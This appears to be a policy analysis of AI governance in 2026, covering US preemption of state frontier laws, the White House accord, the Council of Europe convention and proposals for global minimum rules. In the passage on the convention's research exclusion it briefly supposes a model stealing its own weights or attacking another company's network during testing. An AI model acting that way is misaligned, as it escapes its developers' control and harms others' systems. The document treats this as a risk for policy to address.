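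The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. Courts decide which state laws survive from the text of the preemption clause, so loose wording can remove laws that Congress did not mean to override. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill after safety advocates objected to it.

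Critics objected that Anthropic's draft bill combined preemption with weak federal powers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft turned ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft offered as a template also shows which compromises its sponsor would accept.

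### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments: internal controls on frontier models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

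On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

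The accord gives six companies a common minimum, but each hires its own auditor and none faces a penalty for a bad report. The French breast implant maker PIP also paid its certifier, but that certifier could withdraw a certificate the company needed. The accord may still make a law easier to pass, since companies that already pay auditors lose little if Congress makes audits compulsory.

### The case for a ceiling

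Companies that support a single national rule complain most about duplicated work, and the amount of duplication depends on how similar the state laws are. Suppose writing and maintaining a safety framework for one state costs a developer 10 units. If two more states accept the same document and each adds 1 unit for extra filings, the total is 12. If all three states require different documents, the total is 30. With fifty states, the totals are 59 and 500.

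Compliance also costs small firms more per employee, because much of the work is the same whatever a firm's size. An economic assessment that California's attorney general commissioned in 2019 estimated that complying with the state's privacy law would initially cost $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On those estimates, a firm of ten would pay $5,000 per employee and a firm of five thousand would pay $400.

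Voters in Ohio can't remove California's legislators, yet a California rule on AI models affects the models Ohioans use. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and conducts foreign policy, so it can judge some risks better than a state can. A foreign government that wanted to recognize American safety rules as equivalent to its own would find one national law easier to assess than several state laws.

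The best-known estimates of the cost of differing state laws concern privacy, on which about twenty states have broad laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, estimated in 2022 that fifty separate state privacy laws would cost out-of-state firms $98 billion to $112 billion a year. It extrapolated from cost estimates for existing privacy rules. The real cost is probably far lower, because most state privacy laws passed since then resemble one another and a firm can reuse much of its compliance work.

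Engine, a startup advocacy group that has received money from Google, interviewed small companies for a 2023 study and reported that each additional state privacy law cost them $15,000 to $60,000 or more. This figure is closer to the added cost of a patchwork of state laws, although the study covered few companies and they had an interest in the result.

The Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group, estimated in 2025 that Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending would cost the state about 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The estimate depends on how much the law would slow companies' use of AI, which nobody had observed because Colorado had postponed the law. It also measures the cost of one strict law, and a national law with the same content would impose the same cost everywhere.

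These figures are a poor guide to the cost of complying with the frontier laws. If a large developer needed ten extra employees at $400,000 each to comply with one of them, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the lowest revenue at which the laws apply. Complying with three such laws would cost 2.4 percent if their requirements were separate, but they overlap so much that the total would be closer to 0.8 percent.

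A developer can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point, which means reporting every incident within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, hiring an auditor and publishing one framework. The table contains no case in which obeying one state's law means breaking another's. The laws also don't apply to most small firms, because few can afford to train a model above the threshold. The complaint is stronger against rules such as California's training-data law, which also applies to startups and open-source developers. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and future ones may diverge more.

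### The case for a floor

States often act long before Congress. California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. Congress still has not passed a general one. Companies have had to comply with fifty somewhat different laws, but Americans have gained a protection they would otherwise lack.

States can also test ideas that Congress later borrows. The Great American AI Act took its main duties from the state laws within a year of SB 53's signing, and it expanded the audits that Illinois kept after California and New York had dropped them. CSIS argues for this reason that federal lawmakers should learn from state laws instead of treating them as an obstacle. But so far the states have mostly tested what a legislature will pass. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and because catastrophes are rare, even ten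 years without one would not prove that the law had prevented any.

One state's rule can also benefit people elsewhere. Texans can read the safety frameworks that California requires developers to publish, without any action by their own legislature. This partly answers the objection that California imposes its choices on other states, because its rules bring them benefits as well as burdens.

The strongest reason for a floor is that Congress might set the federal rule too low and then leave it alone. The federal minimum wage last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour. Because it is a floor, thirty states have been able to set higher minimums since, whereas a ceiling would have limited those states to the federal minimum. An AI rule would go out of date much faster than a minimum wage.

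A federal floor, however, lets states strengthen a rule that is too weak but not relax one that is too strict. If one state's extra rule is too strict, a national company may have to follow it. Supporters of a ceiling can reasonably argue that this matters more as more states pass their own rules.

For state frontier AI laws as they stand in 2026, the case for a floor is stronger than the case for a ceiling, because complying with several of them duplicates little work and no federal rule exists to replace them. An expiry date on a ceiling, like the draft's three-year limit, would reduce its risk, but several generations of models would be released in that time. Congress could instead displace state laws only on subjects where the federal law imposes its own duty, or allow one stricter set of rules that any state may copy, as it does for car emissions.

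### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump wants to preempt state laws, and most Democrats won't accept that without strong federal duties, so the most likely bargain is preemption in exchange for those duties. Its value would depend on how much of the state laws survives and whether the federal duties are strict enough to replace the rest. Until a bill becomes law, a developer's legal obligations come from the states. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, the day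 after the six companies are due to have hired their auditors.

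## The Council of Europe treaty and the proposals for a global AI floor

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI. It sets minimum rules and lets countries adopt stricter ones, but it was not in force at the start of December 2026 and barely addresses frontier models. Diplomats and researchers have proposed several other global minimums, most of them aimed at frontier models.

### The Council of Europe convention

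The Framework Convention on AI (Council of Europe, 2024) is a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 European countries that is separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Work on the treaty began in 2019, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries joined the talks.

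Each party to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect general principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and reliability. Suppose a city uses software to pick out welfare claims for fraud investigations. The country must ensure that someone documents the system, that claimants get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. It must also assess and reduce the system's risks, and consider whether to ban some uses of AI. Many of these duties are qualified. A party has to require testing before a system's first use only "where appropriate", and it must provide remedies only as far as its other international obligations already require them.

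Article 22 makes the convention a floor, since nothing in it may limit a party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection". That freedom is limited in practice for EU countries, because under Article 27 they apply EU rules among themselves, and the AI Act rules out most stricter national requirements for the products it covers.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, each party declares whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not name them. A party can change its declaration at any time. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemption"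 is slightly too strong, because a party that picks other measures must still address the risks. However, it would be hard to show that a party had done too little.

Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty excludes national defense entirely. It also excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The research exclusion matters most for frontier models, because a model could steal its own weights or attack another company's network while its developer was still testing it. Unless the parties read the clause on harmful testing broadly, the treaty would have required no precautions.

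Enforcement is light. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must empower an independent national body to oversee compliance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, and any party can leave on about three months' notice. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, so it gives parties no right to shut out products from a country that ignores it. The welfare claimant could still take her government to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older human rights convention.

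The treaty takes effect just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so in practice the three members will have to come from the 19 outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If the other four ratifications came in the last week of December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, two years and seven months after it opened for signature.

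Only the EU has ratified the convention so far, and it had the least to change of any signatory. It had adopted the AI Act before the convention opened for signature, and an EU text reprinted by EU Monitor names the Act as the main law implementing the convention. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but it has not ratified the convention and so is not obliged to apply it.

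### The UN's Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) reports that it drew more than 2,000 participants and had four themes: the opportunities of AI, digital divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by warning of an experiment on societies "without a plan, and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, 2026).

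Several proposals would have governments negotiate a floor in the Dialogue, but its mandate is only to discuss. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) quotes the Dialogue's purpose as an inclusive space to "deliberate". The General Assembly also restricted the Dialogue and the panel to non-military AI, and asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it.

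The technical package that Chatham House takes up from Costa Rica would be a modest first step. It includes shared terms and risk classes, consistent documentation, tests in many languages, and incident reports that governments can exchange. This would reduce fragmentation and let countries compare their rules. It would not be a floor, because a country could document a dangerous model in the agreed format and release it anyway.

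### A binding core for the most capable models

The Geneva foundation ICT4Peace has the most detailed plan for a floor limited to extreme risks. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes three layers:

- A binding treaty would cover loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm.
- Voluntary technical cooperation would cover test methods, incident reports, model documentation and the mutual recognition of conformity assessment.
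- Countries would decide everything else themselves, including deployment rules, online content, data policy and industrial strategy.

Stauffacher's proposal is modeled on banking, where supervisors require extra capital from globally systemic banks but leave much of the rest of finance to national rules. Its core would treat as systemic any AI model trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations that also shows capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". The bottom of that range matches the threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the range is 10 to 100 times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Like the state laws, the core would apply to only a handful of models.

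Requiring both conditions creates a gap. If a developer releases the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the binding core covers it. A rival's model that can do the same six months later is just as dangerous, but it is no longer well beyond the state of the art, so on a literal reading the core excludes it. Requiring only one of the two conditions would close the gap but would also cover more models.

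Stauffacher also leaves open who would punish a breach, and whether a country could impose stricter rules on its own developers for the risks in the core. The national discretion he describes applies only outside the core, so the treaty would need a clause like the convention's Article 22 to allow stricter rules there.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, start from enforcement. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries and leaves the companies to national regulators. It would work like this:

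1. The organization agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes them into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organization audits the country's system and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. Certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

The organization could certify only countries that adopt the trade restrictions, so that a country could not have access to the club's markets while buying from outsiders. It would never need to inspect a model's weights, which may make the arrangement easier for governments and companies to accept.

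All three bodies that inspired the proposal work by making lax supervision expensive. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards for how countries supervise their airlines. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator judged that Mexico did not meet them, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023. Port inspectors can detain a ship that breaks the International Maritime Organization's safety rules, whatever flag it flies, so an owner gains less by registering in a lax country.

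The third body, the Financial Action Task Force, fights money laundering without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere scrutinize customers from those countries more closely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that being placed on its "gray list" reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average.

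The import restriction would be harder to apply to AI. An inspector can see which flag a ship flies, but not whether a car's engineers, who could be in any country, used a foreign chatbot to design it or write its software. A workable version would probably restrict the models themselves and the cloud services that run them. Powerful countries may also escape scrutiny. The task force has put Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates on its gray list, but never a member of the G7.

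### The declarations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a joint appeal by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were not among the signatories. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

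The leaders also want UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The published appeal does not call for binding international oversight, although Garekar (2026) describes it that way in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. It creates no duties and does not specify who would make the companies' testing mandatory.

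Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves the detailed obligations to later agreements, as the UN's 1992 climate convention did. Balakrishnan named two existing bodies whose functions AI might need, the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A convention modeled on the telecommunication union would have far less power than one modeled on the atomic agency.

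On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and align how they classify incidents. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use, stages that the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out.

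The signatories promise to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. A developer's obligations therefore depend on how demanding its country's standards are, and a developer in a country without standards has almost none. The declaration could produce a common way of measuring models, but so far it sets no common minimum for them to meet.

### Floors built on rights

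Other proposals concern everyday uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in May 2026 for a global floor of minimum expectations. In February it had helped organize a roundtable in New Delhi with digital-rights groups from developing countries. The roundtable led to IT for Change's brief *AI Governance from the South* (2026), whose title continues "Redlines to Baselines". Baselines set conditions that every use has to meet, unlike red lines, which forbid a few uses outright.

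GPD would start with red lines. It wants governments to treat them as part of their human rights obligations, pay for the capacity to monitor them, and have the Global Dialogue record them in its official results. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a baseline for one sector, with minimum standards for how governments buy, audit and supervise their own AI systems. That could be easier to adopt than a general floor, because a government can bind its own ministries without having to overcome industry opposition.

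| Proposal | Content of the floor | Whom it would bind | Consequence of falling below it | What stays national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Governments, and private firms as each government chooses | Reports and discussion | Stricter rules, security and defense |
| ICT4Peace | Loss of control and biological, cyber or military misuse | Developers of models above a threshold | Unspecified | Deployment, content, data and industrial policy |
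| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards for civilian AI | Certified countries, which bind their own developers | Loss of trade with certified countries | How to meet the standards, and stricter rules |
| Finland and Norway's appeal | Testing, shared incident reports | Nobody yet | None | Everything for now |
| Singapore's convention | Principles and institutions first | UN members that join | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation |
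| Paris Declaration | Common evaluation and incident reporting | Nine governments and nine companies, voluntarily | None | The safety standards themselves |

### Catastrophes or rights

The economic case is stronger for a narrow floor than for a broad one. If a country's lax rules let a dangerous model escape, other countries would bear part of the damage, so that country has too little reason to be careful on its own. A biased welfare system, by contrast, mostly harms residents of the country that uses it. Stauffacher adds the political argument that rules defined by what a system can do apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models, so rivals can accept them without conceding anything about their own societies.

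The economic argument assumes that governments want to protect their residents, but in the welfare example the government is doing the harm. Human rights treaties exist for that situation, since they give citizens and other governments a standard to hold a state to. A broad floor can also help a small country that faces a large foreign company. Kenya alone has little leverage over an American developer whose hiring tool discriminates, but thirty countries with the same rule have more.

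Governments can pursue both a rights floor and a catastrophic-risk floor. The two need different members and different enforcement, so a single treaty covering both would probably take as long as the harder negotiation. Rights activists could reasonably worry that diplomats would lose interest after finishing a catastrophe treaty. But so far the rights treaty has come first. The Council of Europe got 21 signatures on it when negotiations on catastrophic risks had not started.

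### A fixed threshold or an adjustable one

Computing power is a convenient trigger for legal duties because developers know it before training starts, but the same amount produces more capable models over time. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, far below the proposed core's threshold, and would fall below the EU's threshold eight months later.

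The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission apply the same duties to models below its threshold, based on their abilities and reach. No international body has that power. Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold on a fixed schedule, but governments told the panel not to prescribe policy, so they would have to give it a new mandate or vote on its recommendations.

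A treaty's amendment rules determine whether its thresholds can keep up with the technology. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament can delay it for all the others. That delay is tolerable in a treaty of general principles but would make a numerical threshold unworkable. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better method. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every party without new ratification. The protocol also lets each country take stricter measures, so it sets a minimum that can be raised over time.

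Under the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, states would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. Governments could agree to this sooner than to a fixed rule, because no one has to predict the right rule in advance. But the meeting might not lead to action, and the model may already be on sale by then.

### Everyone or a club

A universal treaty has the legitimacy that a club of countries lacks, but if it requires consensus, the least willing member determines how strict it is. The Council of Europe convention falls between a club and a universal treaty. Countries that took part in the talks may sign it, but any other country outside the organization can join only if every party agrees to invite it. China and India did not take part, so any party could keep either of them out.

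Trager and colleagues propose that a group of willing countries start and use trade to draw in the rest. The Financial Action Task Force grew this way from a G7 initiative, and more than 200 jurisdictions now commit to its standards. The method worked because the founders controlled the banks that everyone else needed. For AI, the founders would need to control the leading models or enough of the customers. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration host some developers, including France's Mistral, but the United States and China, which did not sign it, build far more of the leading models.

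The G20 includes both the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against losing control of AI, and adds that it needs the support of both countries. Twenty governments are easier to convene than the UN's 193, and they include most of the countries with serious AI industries, but most developing countries are not members.

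### Washington and Beijing

The American government has objected to global rules on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration had complained that international bodies promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of their work. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

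Supporters of a floor can reply that most of these proposals involve no central control. Under jurisdictional certification, American officials would enforce American law on American companies. Washington has also come to accept a minimum for its own developers, in the voluntary accord of September 2026, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, though their government did not. But the administration dislikes strict rules as well as foreign ones, and a ban on imports from uncertified countries would hurt American developers. When other countries' minimum tax threatened American companies, Congress drafted a retaliatory tax and the G7 offered an exemption.

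A club could reduce that risk by letting a developer from an uncertified country qualify on its own, if the developer accepts the club's inspectors. OpenAI would then not lose customers over a decision made in Washington, and American companies would have less reason to lobby for retaliation. But the US government would also have less reason to join.

China's position is almost the opposite in form. It says it wants global rules centered on the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It objects to exclusive groups and to limits on other countries' access to technology, above all the American restrictions on advanced chips. Beijing would see a Western offer of chips in exchange for certification as those same restrictions with an inspection added. Garekar reports Balakrishnan as saying that China is determined not to miss the next industrial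 revolution because it missed the first one and suffered a century of humiliation.

Still, a narrow floor might burden China less than it appears to. Since 2023 Chinese law has required developers of public chatbots to assess their security and register with regulators before release, although much of that review concerns political content. Getting China and the United States to trust each other's assurances would be harder, and by late September 2026 they had made only early efforts to set up a dialogue. Neither government has rejected the aim of keeping control of AI, but they disagree about who should write the rules and whether any outsider may check compliance.

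### Access as the price of joining

Developing countries have asked for something in return for taking on new duties. Stauffacher cites a 2024 UN count that found 118 countries belonged to none of seven major international AI initiatives. He argues that without a credible offer of access to the technology, developing countries will see a binding treaty as an attempt by the leaders in AI to keep them from catching up.

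Kenya has no frontier developers to restrain, so a narrow core requires something of it only if enforcement depends on trade. Suppose refusing cheap models from an uncertified country costs Kenya 3 units, and the extra safety is worth 1 to it. Kenya will stay out of the agreement unless it gets more than 2 in return. If Kenya's refusal of those models is worth 0.5 to each of ten existing members, they gain 5 in total and could give Kenya 2.5, leaving everyone better off. However, a voluntary fund would encourage each member to leave the payment to the others.

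Stauffacher suggests regional computing centers, help adapting existing models to local languages, and public money for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The NYU center's framework also includes regional hubs and shared computing, with a voluntary trust fund. Voluntary efforts have a discouraging record. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* notes that 2.2 billion people are still offline after 15 years of advocacy by the UN-backed Broadband Commission.

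Funding that comes with obligations has done better. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and parties could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. In 1990 the rich members created a fund to pay for the switch away from those chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised to share peaceful technology, but many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise.

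Open models are the cheapest form of access, but they fit badly with a binding core because developers cannot recall downloaded weights. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, a risk the Paris signatories acknowledged. Adapting an older open model for crop advice poses little danger, but the core might have to keep the newest models closed, and countries will want those most.

### Would the floor become a ceiling?

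Campaigners for strict rules fear that once an international minimum exists, companies will present it as sufficient and governments will stop there. Some precedents support this fear. A Codex limit for beef is voluntary, but a country that sets a stricter one may have to defend it before a trade panel. American bank regulators have proposed lowering some requirements toward the Basel minimum.

A treaty can remove the legal part of the problem. Under the constitution of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopting one of its conventions cannot affect any law that treats workers better. An AI treaty could copy this rule and add that trade agreements among its parties do not override it. It could also bar countries from citing the treaty as a reason to weaken existing laws, though a government determined to weaken a law would give another reason.

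No treaty clause can stop lobbying, and lobbyists compare countries' rules whether or not a treaty exists. Before any global floor for AI existed, business leaders asked the EU to pause the AI Act, partly because the United States and China had no equivalent. A floor that bound those two countries would have weakened that argument. Lobbying against stricter local rules is most dangerous when the floor is low and the main competitors all do only what it requires.

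### Would a weak floor license a race?

Another worry is that a weak agreement lets companies and governments claim to have dealt with the problem. Before the Geneva meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) wrote in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that nobody disagrees that AI must benefit humanity, and asked whether anything would back up that claim this time. Balakrishnan's speech would strengthen this worry. He said it was too late for a halt and argued that safeguards let countries move faster with confidence, as good brakes do for a fast car. To someone who thinks the speed itself is the danger, safeguards that let countries move faster would make the risk worse.

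Much of what governments have written down so far matches what the leading developers already do. The Paris signatories, for example, will support independent testing "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Writing down current practice has some value, because a developer under pressure from a rival may be tempted to drop it. But a voluntary text does little to prevent that, and the developer can cite it as evidence of good conduct.

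Supporters of a framework convention answer that agreements can start weak and grow. The ozone convention of 1985 contained almost no obligations, and the Montreal Protocol followed within three years. The climate convention of 1992 took five years to produce binding targets for rich countries. The United States never accepted those targets, and global emissions kept rising. Frontier AI has few producers, as in the ozone case, but the money at stake and the lack of a ready substitute make it closer to the climate case.

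Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think a crisis could make global coordination possible. Bank regulation fits that pattern, since the Basel Committee followed the failure of Herstatt and the surcharge on systemic banks followed the 2008 crash. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want an international AI agency before one happens. They are right that some AI disasters might leave nobody able to draft a treaty, but the argument about crises is that they could make agreement possible, not that waiting for one is wise.

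Drafting rules before a crisis can help governments agree on them quickly afterward. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and it took effect in October. They could move that fast partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drafted guidelines on reporting accidents, which governments had left voluntary.

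## How the cases compare on undercutting and enforcement

Governments need a common minimum if they would otherwise undercut each other, and the minimum helps only if someone can enforce it. Researchers have studied undercutting for decades, mostly in pollution control and workers' rights, and have found less of it than the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests. AI may be different, because a rule that slows a developer can cost it much more than a chimney filter costs a factory.

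### Delaware and California

An American company can register in any state and do business in all of them. States collect fees from registration, so they competed by making their company law more favorable to managers, and Delaware won. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) traces the scholarly idea of a race to the bottom to this contest. Critics of free trade later applied the idea to countries.

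David Vogel had already described pressure in the other direction, which he called the California effect. In the 1980s, about half the cars that Germany exported to the United States went to California, which had very strict exhaust limits. According to *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009), German carmakers had already paid to clean up their engines, so they joined environmentalists in demanding similar rules in Germany and the rest of Europe, where their rivals would have to pay too.

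The Delaware and California cases differ mainly in whose law applies. A company incorporated in Delaware is governed by Delaware company law even when it operates in other states, much as French liqueur could be sold in Germany under French alcohol rules after the Cassis de Dijon ruling. A car sold in Los Angeles has to meet California's emissions limits wherever it was built. Lax rules at home therefore help a firm much more when other places recognize them than when the place of sale sets the rules.

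Even then, undercutting needs favorable conditions. Vogel and Kagan cite work by Debora Spar and David Yoffie, who expect firms to weaken rules when their products or main inputs are similar everywhere, rules differ a lot between countries, and moving is cheap. A steelworks doesn't meet the last condition because its owner can't move the furnaces.

The California effect has conditions of its own. It is most likely when:

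- the rule concerns the product itself and not the way a firm makes it;
- the strict market is large compared with the exporter's home market;
- complying costs less than losing the sales;
- the exporting country's main customers have stricter rules than it does.

The larger the strict market, the more likely a firm is to meet its standard everywhere. Suppose a carmaker sells 60 cars at home and 40 in a strict export market, and a cleaner engine adds 1 to the cost of each car. Cleaning up every car costs 100, while making two versions costs 40 plus the expense of a second production line. If the second line costs more than 60, the firm will sell the clean car at home as well, although no law there requires it. If the strict market took 80 of the 100 cars, the firm would do this whenever a second line cost more than 20.

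For AI, the cost of a "second line", meaning a separate version for one country, depends on the kind of rule. If a government regulates how developers train a model, a separate version could require another training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If it requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, the developer can switch the notice on country by country. Rules about training should therefore spread more easily than rules about what users see.

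One rule of the second kind may have spread anyway. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic explained how it was adding a hidden statistical mark to Claude's text, partly to comply with the EU AI Act. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who dislikes the law, thought the company had gone further than the law seemed to require. If people outside Europe also get marked text, a European rule has changed a product elsewhere, though one company's choice is weak evidence of a general effect.

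The distinction between products and production methods usually holds, but there are exceptions. The EU once threatened to ban fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps. A pelt doesn't show how the animal was caught, yet Canada tightened its trapping rules, and the United States did so to a lesser extent. The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, however, did not change American law. Vogel and Kagan report Sebastian Princen's explanation that changing traps cost the Americans little, while giving up hormones would have cost them a lot.

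### What researchers have measured

Greenhill and colleagues used data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 to test for a California effect in workers' rights, meaning that a country's rules on unions and collective bargaining follow those of the countries that buy its exports. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protections tended to have stricter laws themselves. The effect was weaker for how workers were treated in practice.

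*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) tested whether a country's labour standards moved with those of other countries. It used scores for 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002, based on 37 kinds of violation, and compared each country's score with the average for all the others, weighted by GDP. If the rest of the world consisted of one country with a GDP of 80 and a score of 20, and another with a GDP of 20 and a score of 30, that average would be 22.

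When other countries' standards fell by one standard deviation, a country's own standards fell by 3.8 percent. Most of the effect came from weaker enforcement rather than weaker laws, and it was strongest among countries whose standards were already low.

Together with the work of Greenhill and colleagues, this suggests that a government might pass a strict law to please its customers, then leave it unenforced to please investors. Neither study tests this directly, but an AI treaty that only checked whether countries had passed the right laws would be open to the same tactic.

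One weakness of this method is that scores also move together when countries improve together. Davies and Vadlamannati inferred a downward race because average scores fell over the period. In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) tested the downward direction separately, using only cases in which a country's competitors had got worse since the year before. They also chose the competitors more carefully, giving most weight to countries that sold similar goods in large quantities. For example, changes in China threaten Cambodia's clothing factories more than changes in an oil exporter of the same size.

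There was no evidence of a race to the bottom in either of two panels, one of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and one of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. The estimated effect was 0.004 in the first panel, with a standard error of 0.025, and slightly negative in the second. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Tests for "regulatory chill", in which governments hold off from improving standards because their competitors haven't improved theirs, also found no sign of it.

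Their test is closer to what people mean by a race to the bottom, so it deserves more weight. But it covers competition for export sales, while Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, so both could be right. Davies and Vadlamannati also point out that a race can start even if lower standards attract no investment, as long as politicians believe they do.

For pollution, the best evidence of firms moving comes from American air quality law. After 1970 the federal government set national limits for several pollutants and each year labeled the counties that exceeded them. Factories in those counties faced much tougher oversight than similar factories elsewhere. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2010) used this difference to compare American multinationals between 1966 and 1999. The law led regulated firms to hold 5.3 percent more assets abroad and produce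 9 percent more there. The growth did not go disproportionately to developing countries, though one would expect that if the firms were looking for lax rules.

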